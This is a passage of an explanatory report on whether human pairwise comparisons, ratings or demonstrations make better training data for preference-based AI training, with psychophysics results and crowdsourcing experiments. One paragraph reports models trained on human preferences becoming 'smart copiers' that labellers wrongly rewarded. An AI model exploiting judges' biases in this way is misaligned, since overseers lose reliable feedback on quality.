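# When Human Pairwise Judgments Beat Human Demonstrations and When They Fail

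## Comparing, rating and demonstrating

Preference-based training uses human judgments to shape an AI system. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and say which is better, and a training procedure then makes outputs like the chosen ones more likely. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he was still revising in November 2026, lists two other parts: imitation of written examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human preferences matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as style.

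Developers who train models on pairwise judgments assume that people can pick the better of two outputs more reliably than they can score a single output or produce a good one themselves. This assumption combines two claims, one about scoring and one about producing, and whether it is true depends on the task and the person.

A person who writes a summary of a news article gives a demonstration. A person who scores a finished summary from 1 to 7 gives a rating (or absolute judgment). A person who reads two summaries of the same article and chooses the better one makes a comparison (or pairwise judgment). This report calls anyone who rates or compares a "judge"; people in other fields say annotator, marker or labeller.

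Writing a summary, rating one and comparing two require different work. A writer has to find the main points and put them into good sentences. A rater has to know what a 5 looks like and apply the same standard a hundred summaries later. Someone comparing two summaries needs neither skill, but their choice doesn't show whether either summary is good.

The example is close to a real project. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, then tried them on news articles. They used all three kinds of data. The demonstrations were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Hired labellers made 64,832 comparisons and also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

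Developers choose separately what the judge does and what the training procedure receives. Many labelling projects ask judges to mark a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". This is a comparison even if the answer is recorded as a number, because the judge sees both items and places them relative to each other. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons. Lambert describes a common method, which pairs the highest-rated of several answers with a random lower-rated one.

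### How each answer becomes training data

Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. They show the model an article with its human summary and adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns each word of that summary a higher probability. Stiennon and colleagues point to two weaknesses in this method. The objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, because both depart from the human text. The model also learns to imitate the bad summaries in the collection along with the good ones.

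Researchers can use ratings to train a second model that predicts the score a person would give. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) fitted such a model to 2,500 human ratings of 500 summaries and used its predictions to train summarisers. Judges preferred the resulting summaries to those of the leading systems of the time, which had learned from 287,000 pairs of documents and reference summaries. Ratings are therefore a workable source of training data, and anyone arguing for comparisons has to show that they work better than ratings.

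Developers usually use comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with a small final layer added to output a single number. The reward model scores each of the two summaries alongside the article, and training pushes the chosen summary's score above the rejected one's. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model being trained writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards summaries with higher scores. Because no person needs to look at these new summaries, a modest number of human choices can guide training on a very large number of them.

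There is a brake on the process. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score as the reward but

reward = score − β log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary, p₀ is the probability that the original fine-tuned model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that the original model would almost never have written costs the new model something. Without this term, the language model could drift towards text quite unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little.

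In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned these steps into the standard recipe with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors. The training data included demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and, for 33,000 prompts, the contractors' rankings of several model outputs, which break down into pairs. They used a further 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, for reinforcement learning. The demonstrations complemented the comparisons by making the model good enough for its outputs to be worth comparing.

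Some newer methods, most famously direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods normally use the same formula for turning choices into scores.

### Turning choices into scores

That formula descends from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people are inconsistent: the same judge, given the same two handwriting samples on different days, sometimes reverses the verdict. He supposed that each look at an item produces a momentary impression somewhere on an inner scale, and that these impressions scatter in a bell curve around a typical value. The judge picks whichever item makes the higher impression at that moment. If two items lie far apart on the scale the judge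 almost always picks the same one, and if they lie close together the choices are mixed. The share of choices therefore gives the distance between the items:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two items on the scale. σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions they make, so an ambiguous item has a large σ. x₁₂ is the share of judgments in favour of item 1, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes roughly 1. r is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. A judge in a generous mood sees both items as better than usual, which makes r positive. Thurstone's simplest case sets r to zero and gives every item the same σ, which serves as the unit of measurement. The square root is then √2, and the law becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂.

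The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve. The two have nearly the same shape, but the logistic one is easier to calculate with:

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

P(A over B) is the probability that a judge chooses summary A over summary B, a and b are the summaries' scores, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. Then b − a is −1, e⁻¹ is about 0.368, and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The scale therefore has no natural zero, so Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of human-written summaries to 0.

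Training uses the formula to infer scores from judges' choices. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the judge's choice, and adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B, and the larger loss leads to a larger adjustment of the scores.

Judges sometimes misread the question or press the wrong button, even when one summary is far better than the other and the formula predicts almost no mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

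Pooling many judges causes a more serious problem. Suppose 60% of judges always prefer short summaries and 40% always prefer long ones. The formula gives the short summary a quality advantage of 0.4, the same as if every judge had wavered between two nearly equal texts. Thurstone thought pooling was safe only if prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. Swamy and colleagues grant that the Bradley-Terry assumption is not reasonable for data from many raters, though they use it for most of their analysis. Developers also use it because it is simple and tends to work.

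### Two claims in one argument

The modern case for comparisons comes mainly from two publications. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without writing a reward function. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds, and about 700 were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks.

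They gave two reasons for working this way. It opens up tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, and people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The paper supports the second claim only with an informal observation, and doesn't count how often people contradicted themselves under either method. Its experiment testing comparisons against scores replaced people with a program that knew the true reward and supplied either choices or exact totals. Choices worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the network struggled to predict the totals. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better. Because the program never made a mistake, these results show which format a neural network fits more easily,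 but not which one people find easier to judge.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". By "easier" they meant needing less labour, less effort or fewer insights, though they also allowed the term to refer to computational complexity. They argued that to demonstrate a long task well, a person must work out which actions lead to success, whereas a judge only has to look at the result and the learning algorithm can work out the actions. A system that copies its teacher will also rarely become much better than the teacher. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving it, but they expected evaluation to be easier again when the user also wants an explanation.

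The assumption that judging is easier than producing does not favour comparisons over ratings. Leike and colleagues list scores among the possible kinds of feedback, and someone who gives a summary 5 out of 7 is judging it, as is someone who picks it from a pair. If judging is easier than producing but comparing is no easier than rating, developers should collect judgments, but scores would serve as well as comparisons. If comparing is easier than rating but people can write excellent summaries without much trouble, developers have little reason to give up demonstrations. The usual short version of the argument omits this distinction. Lambert, for instance, explains the success of preference data by saying that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to generate a good one, which does not settle whether to collect comparisons or ratings.

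### Agreement and correctness

A judgment can be quick and comfortable but wrong, so both claims also need a measure of quality. People often confuse two such measures, reliability and validity. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, defines reliability as consistency and validity as correctness relative to a desired standard. Judgments of summaries are reliable if the same judge, or another one, gives the same answers again, and valid if the answers reflect how good the summaries really are.

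The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) uses a bathroom scale to illustrate the difference between reliability and validity. A scale is unreliable if its reading varies each time the same person steps on it, even if it is right on average, while one that always shows five pounds too much is reliable but less valid. Poor reliability limits validity, but good reliability does not guarantee it. For example, a scale could give very steady readings over a hundred weighings, but they would not be valid measurements of height.

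These two failings come from random error and shared bias. Averaging many judgments reduces random error, which varies from one judgment to the next, but not shared bias, which pushes all judges the same way.

The effect is worse with comparisons. Suppose each judge independently picks the better of two summaries 84% of the time. Two judges will then agree on 73% of pairs, and a majority vote of three will be right 93% of the time. Now suppose a misleading feature, such as a confident tone, makes each judge pick the *worse* summary 84% of the time. Two judges will still agree on 73% of pairs, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the agreement rate. But a majority of three will be right only 7% of the time and a majority of five only 3%, so adding judges just makes the wrong answer look more certain.

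People who lift two objects of the same mass but different sizes, for example, judge the smaller one to be heavier. *Low-level sensory processes play a more crucial role than high-level cognitive ones* summarises research in which people still felt the difference after many trials, and even when they knew the weights were equal. A panel of judges comparing such a pair would agree almost unanimously on a difference in weight that does not exist. The illusion does not indicate poor sensitivity to weight, since Wolf and Drewing (2020), in *The size-weight illusion comes along with improved weight discrimination*, report that people are better at telling objects of equal size apart by weight under the lifting conditions that produce the illusion.

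*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, reports a similar result for summaries. Researchers trained models on human preferences between summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and the models became what they called "smart copiers", mostly lifting sentences from the original. The labellers liked copied text and gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, so more labels from the same people would have reinforced the copying.

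Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their choices throughout. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points), while researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4). Labellers therefore had little room to improve by this measure. But the measure was agreement with the researchers' own opinions, and the researchers disagreed with one another on about a quarter of the pairs.

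## Why people tell things apart better than they rate them

OpenAI's researchers could check their labellers' judgments only against other people's opinions. Psychologists can check people's judgments of tones or lines against the actual frequency or length. In psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities to what people perceive, researchers have spent more than a century measuring how well people compare such things and how well they rate them.

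### Naming one tone at a time

The standard test of rating in this field is absolute identification. An experimenter takes a set of items that differ in only one respect, such as tones of different pitch, and numbers them from lowest to highest. The participant then hears one tone at a time, in random order, and tries to give its number. *Relativity in Human Judgment* (Laming, 2025) describes a 1952 version in which the psychologist Pollack used between 2 and 14 tones from 100 to 8,000 hertz. Each tone lasted 2.5 seconds, listeners learned the right answer after every response, and the next tone came about 25 seconds later. Nobody made a mistake with up to four tones, but errors began at five and increased as more tones were added.

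Laming estimates that the same range contains about 2,000 just noticeable differences, though listeners can name only about five tones in it. A just noticeable difference is the step at which people hearing two tones in close succession tell them apart 75% of the time.

Researchers usually express the limit in bits. Someone who always identifies two equally common tones correctly transmits one bit of information per answer, and each doubling of the number of tones adds another bit, so perfect performance on eight tones would be three bits. Pollack's listeners levelled off at 2.3 bits however many tones he added. Since 2^2.3 is about 4.9, their answers carried as much information as the flawless naming of five tones. Laming collects similar results for other senses, of which these are a selection:

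| What people identified | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Area of a circle | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| Angle of a line | 4.5 | 22.6 |

The psychologist George Miller made the puzzle famous in 1956. He averaged the results then available and got 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, with a range from 3 to 15. Laming prefers a limit of five. He attributes the highest figures to built-in reference points, because people can compare a pointer with the marks on either side of it and a slanting line with the vertical. His table also contains values between six and eight for areas and lengths, so five is only a rough figure.

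Poor hearing or eyesight can't explain the limit. In one experiment that Laming reports, people identified ten tones that differed only in loudness, with steps between neighbours that ranged from 0.25 to 6 decibels. Wider steps kept making the tones easier to tell apart in pairs, but people soon stopped getting better at identifying them. People can also distinguish two neighbouring items almost perfectly on their own, yet confuse the same two in a set of ten.

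Finer scales do not help either. People reporting the position of a pointer transmitted about the same amount of information whether they could use any number from 0 to 100 or only the positions that occurred. Miller noted that psychologists had long used seven-point scales because they suspected that finer ones added little, and they were about right, at least for pitch.

### The exceptions

Some people escape the limit. Miller mentioned musicians with absolute pitch, who can name 50 or 60 pitches, and admitted that he could not explain them. Practice can also help, though researchers long believed otherwise. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky reportedly shut himself in a soundproof booth for days to practise on tones and barely improved. But in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2009), twelve people practised on 30 line lengths over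 ten sessions, gained about 0.8 bits on average and were still improving at the end. *Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2010) summarises a longer series of experiments, in which 22 of 58 people got past nine items. The best reached the equivalent of 17.5 out of 36 after about ten hours, which is well above five but still far short of what people can do with pairs.

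For text, the most important exception to this limit is items that vary in more than one way. People easily recognise hundreds of faces, which differ in many ways at once. Miller described an experiment with tones that varied in six respects, including pitch, loudness, duration and location, with five possible values for each. Listeners who rated all six transmitted 7.2 bits, equivalent to about 150 distinct tones, but their judgments of each feature were cruder, averaging only 1.2 bits.

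Summaries, like faces, vary in many ways, so a reader can tell hundreds of them apart. But a labeller who has to score each one for overall quality must put all those differences on a single scale. That seems more like naming tones than recognising faces, though this is only an analogy. Laming, who has school examiners in mind, grants that results with tones may not carry over to examination scripts.

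### Do people remember magnitudes or only differences?

One possible reason naming is so much harder than telling apart is that people keep no lasting record of how loud or how long something was. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) turned this idea into a mathematical model called the relative judgment model. In this model, a listener estimates the difference between the present tone and the previous one, then adds it to the previous tone's number, which the experimenter has just announced. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds three steps higher, the listener answers 7.

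Traces of earlier differences between tones distort the listener's sense of the current difference, and converting that difference into one of the permitted numbers adds a second error, which takes up a roughly constant share of the response scale. If the experimenter adds more tones, the numbers are closer together on the scale and the listener confuses more of them. Spreading the tones further apart doesn't help, because the second error comes from choosing the number.

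The main evidence for the model is that answers depend on what came before. People answer as if each item were closer to the previous one than it really is, and slightly farther from the ones before that. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment that had looked for such effects without finding strong ones. They also describe a simpler task in which people sorted tones into high and low. People did well only when the previous tone determined the answer, for example when it belonged to the low group and the new tone was lower still. The task would have been trivial for anyone who could remember the boundary between the two groups.

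*Absolute Judgments Are Relative* (Lockhead, 2004) describes an experiment with three tones. Two stayed the same throughout, while the third was sometimes close to them in loudness and sometimes far from them. People were worse at identifying the two unchanged tones when the third was far away, even though it was then harder to mistake for the others. Lockhead argues that this happens because listeners compare each tone with the one before, and large changes in loudness are harder to judge than small ones.

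Brown, Marley and Lacouture challenged this model in 2007, pointing out that people are especially accurate after the very largest jumps, where the model leaves more room for error. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model predicts some improvement there, though too little, and that it fits better if people sometimes refer back to the item before last. But he conceded that if people could refer back to any earlier item, the model would in effect contain the long-term memories it was meant to do without.

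Guest, Adelman and Kent challenged the model more directly in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (2016) by asking people to perform the step it assumes they can do. Sixteen students saw lines of eight lengths, one at a time, and said how many sizes separated each line from the one before, from 0 to 7. Even when the same line appeared twice in a row, they answered 0 only 35% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing, and for large differences they did no better than chance. The researchers then identified each line by adding the reported difference to the previous line's true number. This was much less accurate than when other students identified the lines directly. Guest and colleagues concluded that people mostly identify a line by comparing it with remembered examples of all eight lengths.

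They acknowledge that the relative judgment model might describe an unconscious process that people cannot perform on request. The result is also hard to use against comparisons in general, because the students had to put a number on the difference between two lines, which is itself a rating, rather than say which line was longer. The experiment shows that people can be poor at saying *how much* two things differ, which is a reason for caution about labelling projects that ask whether one answer is "slightly" or "much" better.

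The dispute remains open, and Guest and colleagues saw only slightly more evidence against the relative view than for it. Both sides agree that the limit exists and that recent items disturb judgments of the current one, and the case for collecting comparisons depends only on these two facts.

### What a comparison cancels

Unsteady standards are a problem within one person, and different people also have different standards. Some judges give low scores to everything and others are generous. Researchers call this habit severity. A simple model of a rating is

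rating = quality + severity + random error

where severity is a negative number for a harsh judge and a positive one for a lenient judge. Suppose summary A is better than summary B by 1 point. Across judges, severity has a standard deviation of 1, and the random error in each rating also has a standard deviation of 1. All of these vary independently and follow normal curves.

If one judge rates A and another rates B, the gap between their ratings is

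gap = 1 + (s₁ − s₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two judges' severities and e₁ and e₂ are their random errors. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the gap has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Its average is 1, half a standard deviation above zero. The ratings therefore put A ahead of B 69% of the time.

Now let one judge compare the two summaries, and suppose that people compare by forming an impression of each item and choosing the stronger, as Thurstone thought. The judge's severity shifts both impressions equally and drops out:

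gap = 1 + (e₁ − e₂)

The variance falls to 2 and the standard deviation to about 1.41, and the judge chooses correctly 76% of the time. Thurstone's law gives the same standard deviation. Each impression has a variance of 2, half of which comes from severity, so two impressions by the same judge have a correlation r of 0.5, and the square root in the law is √(2 + 2 − 2), or about 1.41.

The advantage of comparisons over ratings grows as judges differ more in severity. If the standard deviation of severity is 2 instead of 1, ratings by two different judges give the right order only 62% of the time, while a comparison is still right 76% of the time.

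However, severity cancels just as well when one judge *rates* both summaries, because subtracting one rating from the other removes the same term, leaving 76%. In this model, then, the gain comes from having one person judge both items, and a developer can get it from ratings by giving each labeller all the answers to a prompt. A developer who already has ratings from different judges for different answers can also estimate each judge's severity and subtract it, as some examiners do with essay marks.

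In practice, ratings will be right somewhat less than 76% of the time. A scale with few points produces ties, and a labeller who gives both summaries a 5 has not ranked them. The labeller's severity may also drift between the two ratings. The previous item skews ratings in a similar way, since a summary that follows a terrible one is nudged differently from one that follows an excellent one. If the labeller's severity on the two occasions has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap is 3 and the ratings are right 72% of the time. A labeller's standard has less time to shift when they look at both summaries together.

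Comparisons can't remove a preference that applies to one item more than to the other. A judge who prefers long summaries will favour the longer of two whether rating or comparing them. Comparing cancels out the judge's severity, but it also cancels out the summaries' general level of quality, so a choice doesn't show whether either summary is good.

### Seeing two items instead of one

Pairs have a second advantage, even with a single, perfectly steady judge. Signal detection theory, which describes decisions based on noisy evidence, explains it. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone who hears what might be footsteps on a foggy night and must decide whether a person is there. The theory treats the evidence as a single number that tends to be higher when somebody is there but varies between occasions. The observer says "yes" whenever the number exceeds a threshold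 called the criterion.

How well an observer can do depends on sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). It is the difference between the average evidence when a person is there and when no one is, divided by the standard deviation of the evidence. For an observer with a d′ of 1, the evidence might average 0 when the street is empty and 1 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If both situations are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is halfway, at 0.5. The evidence then falls on the correct side of the criterion 69% of the time.

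Now give the same observer two streets, exactly one of which has a person in it, and ask which. The observer picks the street with the stronger evidence. The difference between the two pieces of evidence averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, so the choice is right 76% of the time:

single item: P(correct) = Φ(d′ / 2) = Φ(0.5) = 69%

pair: P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(0.71) = 76%

Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. The percentages match those in the rating example because the arithmetic happens to be the same, but this example has no severity to cancel.

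The observer does better on pairs because a pair supplies two pieces of evidence about one question, not because the observer listens any better. If the observer gave a separate yes or no for each of the two streets, and we tossed a coin whenever the answers matched, we would find the right street 69% of the time. If the observer instead reported the strength of each impression as an exact number, we could subtract one from the other and find the right street 76% of the time. So 69% accuracy on single items and 76% on pairs is no evidence that people judge better when they compare. A fair test has to allow for the factor of √2.

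The predicted factor does not always hold. *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition* (Langley, 2006) reports that experiments on detecting signals confirm it, but that it failed in all three of Langley's own discrimination experiments, even though they used conditions that earlier research had suggested were ideal for the theory.

Real observers also choose poor criteria. Landy notes that people are bad at choosing one when the thing they are looking for is rare, as weapons are in luggage. If the observer in the fog demands very strong evidence by setting the criterion at 1.5, accuracy on single streets drops from 69% to 62%, because the observer misses most of the people who are there. With two streets, the observer doesn't need a criterion. This part of the advantage really helps the judge, because the paired question removes a decision that people make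 badly.

Sometimes, though, people judge single items about as precisely as pairs. In the traditional way of measuring sensitivity to weight, people lifted a standard weight and then a second one, and said whether the second was heavier. In 1928 Wever and Zener left out the standard and had people judge each weight alone. Laming reports that their judgments were about as precise, with half as much lifting, and that a later experiment with salt solutions gave the same result. Signal detection theory suggests that because the standard never changed, lifting it again gave people no new information once they had a feel for it. Laming suggests that without the standard, people used the preceding weights as a substitute. When the items are similar and come in quick succession, people can evidently keep a standard in mind well enough to judge each item alone.

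### How order and delay add error

People usually examine the two items in a pair one at a time, so they must remember the first while examining the second. Stewart and colleagues cite many experiments in which people heard two tones and said whether they were the same. Memory for the first tone faded quickly during a silent gap, and a similar tone played between the two weakened it further.

Suppose, in the signal-detection calculation, that remembering the first item adds a further random error with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the difference rises from 2 to 3, and accuracy on pairs falls from 76% to 72%. If the extra error has a standard deviation of 1.41, accuracy on pairs falls to 69%, the same as for single items.

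Showing both items at once should reduce the problem. In another task by Guest and colleagues, students saw a line in the middle of the screen, surrounded by lines of all eight lengths, and had to find the one that matched. They were more accurate than when they identified lines from memory, though still far from perfect. Two long texts are harder to compare than two lines because nobody can read both at once, but a reader with both on the screen can at least go back and check.

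Order can also bias judgments consistently towards the first or the second of two equal items, which psychologists call time-order error. Stewart and colleagues note that the influence of preceding items, which is prominent in absolute identification, also appears when people judge the relative intensity of two stimuli.

Suppose the first item in every pair gets a bonus of 0.5, and the observer again has a d′ of 1. The observer is then right 86% of the time when the better item comes first and only 64% of the time when it comes second. Researchers who randomise the order will see an average of 75%, just below the original 76%, and may not notice the bias. If two equally good items are always shown in the same order, the observer will choose the first one 64% of the time, which looks like a real difference in quality. Randomising the order brings each item's share back to 50%, but each choice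 is still biased toward whichever item comes first.

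## When lower noise is worth less information

A judge choosing the better of two summaries conveys at most one bit of information, because there are only two possible answers. Rating a summary from 0 to 100 allows 101 answers, or up to 6.7 bits, though Pollack's listeners never conveyed more than 2.3 bits when naming tones. A comparison can therefore be more accurate than a rating and still give a developer less information.

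Ratings of two summaries can be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher, but the ratings can't be recovered from the comparison. The data-processing inequality, from information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about the thing measured. This seems to prove that comparisons can at best be as informative as ratings.

The proof only covers comparisons calculated from ratings. A person who compares two summaries directly makes a new measurement, with its own errors. If people form an impression of each summary, as Thurstone supposed, then the rating and the choice are both derived from those impressions, and neither is derived from the other. Turning an impression into a number can add errors that a choice avoids, such as uncertainty about what a 5 means. Only an experiment can show whether the rating or the choice loses more information.

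### Seven tasks asked in two ways

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each task, they paid 100 workers 20 cents each and randomly gave each worker one of two versions. In one, workers gave a number for each item, such as the distance in miles between two American cities. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and said which had the higher number.

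The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no true score, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, an extended version of the work, print different figures for several tasks. In each cell, the figure for comparing comes first and the figure for rating second:

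| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Time, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6%, 18% | 6%, 17% | 98 s, 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13%, 17% | 13%, 17% | 31 s, 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17%, 46% | 17%, 20% | 84 s, 305 s |
| Frequency of piano notes | 20%, 31% | 20%, 29% | 66 s, 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40%, 46% | 40%, 42% | 144 s, 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22%, 27% | 31%, 35% | 105 s, 185 s |
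| Quality of taglines | 29%, 31% | 44%, 42% | 251 s, 342 s |

In the 2014 figures, comparing items was more accurate and faster than scoring them on all seven tasks. Both scores in each pair came from the same worker, so differences in severity between workers can't explain the extra errors in scoring. Ties may explain some of them, especially on taglines, which workers rated out of 10.

The most striking result, 17% against 46% on city distances, is also the least certain. The 2015 version gives 20% instead of 46%, and Shah and colleagues don't explain the change. The 2014 table lists 144 seconds as the time for comparing spelling, but the 2015 table lists it as the time for rating distances, so someone may have mixed up columns in one of them. On the 2015 figures, comparing still does better than rating on six of the seven tasks, all but taglines, though by only two or three points on spelling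 and distances.

The times are for a whole task, and the two versions of a task may not have required the same number of answers, so the times don't show how long a single judgment takes.

### How much lower the noise must be

Shah and colleagues also worked out how these errors add up when a developer pools many judgments. Suppose n judgments are available for d items. If each item gets n/d ratings, and the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of σ_c, the average rating of an item has a squared error of

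ratings: dσ_c² / n

For comparisons they assumed Thurstone's model, with every pair compared equally often and a standard deviation of σ_o for the noise in a comparison. They could not find the exact error, but they proved that, for a large enough n, the best method's worst-case squared error per item lies between two limits:

comparisons: between 0.0008κ × dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o² / n

κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o))

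B is the furthest that any item's quality can be from the average. All three expressions contain d/n, so doubling the number of judgments halves the error under either method, and more data doesn't change which one is more accurate. The choice depends only on the two noise levels and the spread of quality, which a developer can estimate in a small pilot study.

However, the limits are too far apart to give a usable threshold. If B and σ_o are both 1, κ is about 0.022. Comparisons are then certain to be better only if ratings are more than 100 times as noisy, and ratings are certain to be better only if they are less than about 1/240 as noisy as comparisons. Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary for later work.

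For a large number of items that are all close in quality, ordinary statistics gives a more useful answer. Each item takes part in 2n/d comparisons. A choice between two nearly equal items carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a numerical estimate of their difference with the same noise. The squared error per item is therefore about

(π/2) × σ_o² / (2n/d) ≈ 0.79 × dσ_o² / n

and comparisons win if σ_o is less than 1.13σ_c. Subtracting one rating from another gives a difference with a noise of √2σ_c, or 1.41σ_c. Comparing directly must therefore cut the noise by at least a fifth before it pays.

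The lower error rates in the table do not alone show which method is better. The 2015 version concluded from them that σ_o is usually less than σ_c. The journal version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016), correctly concludes only that σ_o is less than √2σ_c, which is compatible with either method being better.

The 2014 figures for piano notes show roughly how accurate comparisons must be to beat ratings. Ratings put 31% of pairs in the wrong order, while comparisons were wrong 20% of the time. By the formula for close items, comparisons beat the same number of ratings if they are wrong less than about 27% of the time, so here they win easily. But each comparison requires listening to two notes. If listening is most of the work, it is fairer to match one comparison with two ratings. The threshold then falls to about 19%, and the two methods are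 nearly equal. The same reasoning applies to long texts, where reading takes most of the judge's time.

Very low noise causes a different problem. Thurstone's method infers distance from inconsistency, so if every judge chooses A, the data show only that A is better. Even perfectly accurate comparisons would therefore reveal only the order of the items, whereas perfectly accurate ratings would also reveal the distances between them. This dependence on noise is why κ appears in the limits. As the spread of quality grows relative to the noise, κ shrinks towards zero, and Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of comparisons then grows without bound.

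### Getting the distances right and getting the order right

Shah and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks by pooling workers' real answers. They drew five workers who had rated items and five who had compared them, estimated every item's value from each group, and repeated this 100 times. They rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, then measured the average squared error and Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau is about 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

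| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating | Tau, comparing | Tau, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

On spelling, ratings had the smaller squared error but comparisons gave the better order. This can happen because squared error depends on the size of the mistakes, not on whether they change the order. Suppose four items have true values of −1, 0, 0.1 and 1. Estimates of −1, 0.1, 0 and 1 have a very small squared error but put the middle two items in the wrong order, while estimates of −1, −0.6, 0.7 and 1 have a much larger squared error but get the order right.

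The reversal is weak evidence for ratings because the gap of 0.008 is tiny compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for ratings). Stretching the estimates also removed one advantage of ratings by giving comparisons a zero and a unit, which they otherwise lack.

For the city distances, a tau of 0.085 means that pooled ratings put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. That matches the 2014 error rate for single workers but is hard to reconcile with the 2015 figure of 20%, since pooling five people should not make the order so much worse. Yet the 2015 version reprints the pooled results unchanged. This task is therefore a poor guide to how much comparing helps.

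A developer who needs only the order can do without Thurstone's formula or the Bradley-Terry model. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that when the pairs are random, ranking items simply by how many comparisons they have won finds the top items with close to the fewest comparisons any method could need. This method does not rely on a formula for how judges choose, which is useful because such formulas often fit real data badly.

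### Which pairs to compare

Another practical advantage of ratings is that nobody has to decide which items to pair. That choice matters, and it can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each item and a line between any two that judges compare. Shah and colleagues analysed several such graphs. In a complete graph, judges compare every item with every other. In an expander, judges compare each item with only a few others, but the lines spread so widely that no group of items is nearly cut off. In a dumbbell, the items form two halves, with every possible line inside each half and a single line between them.

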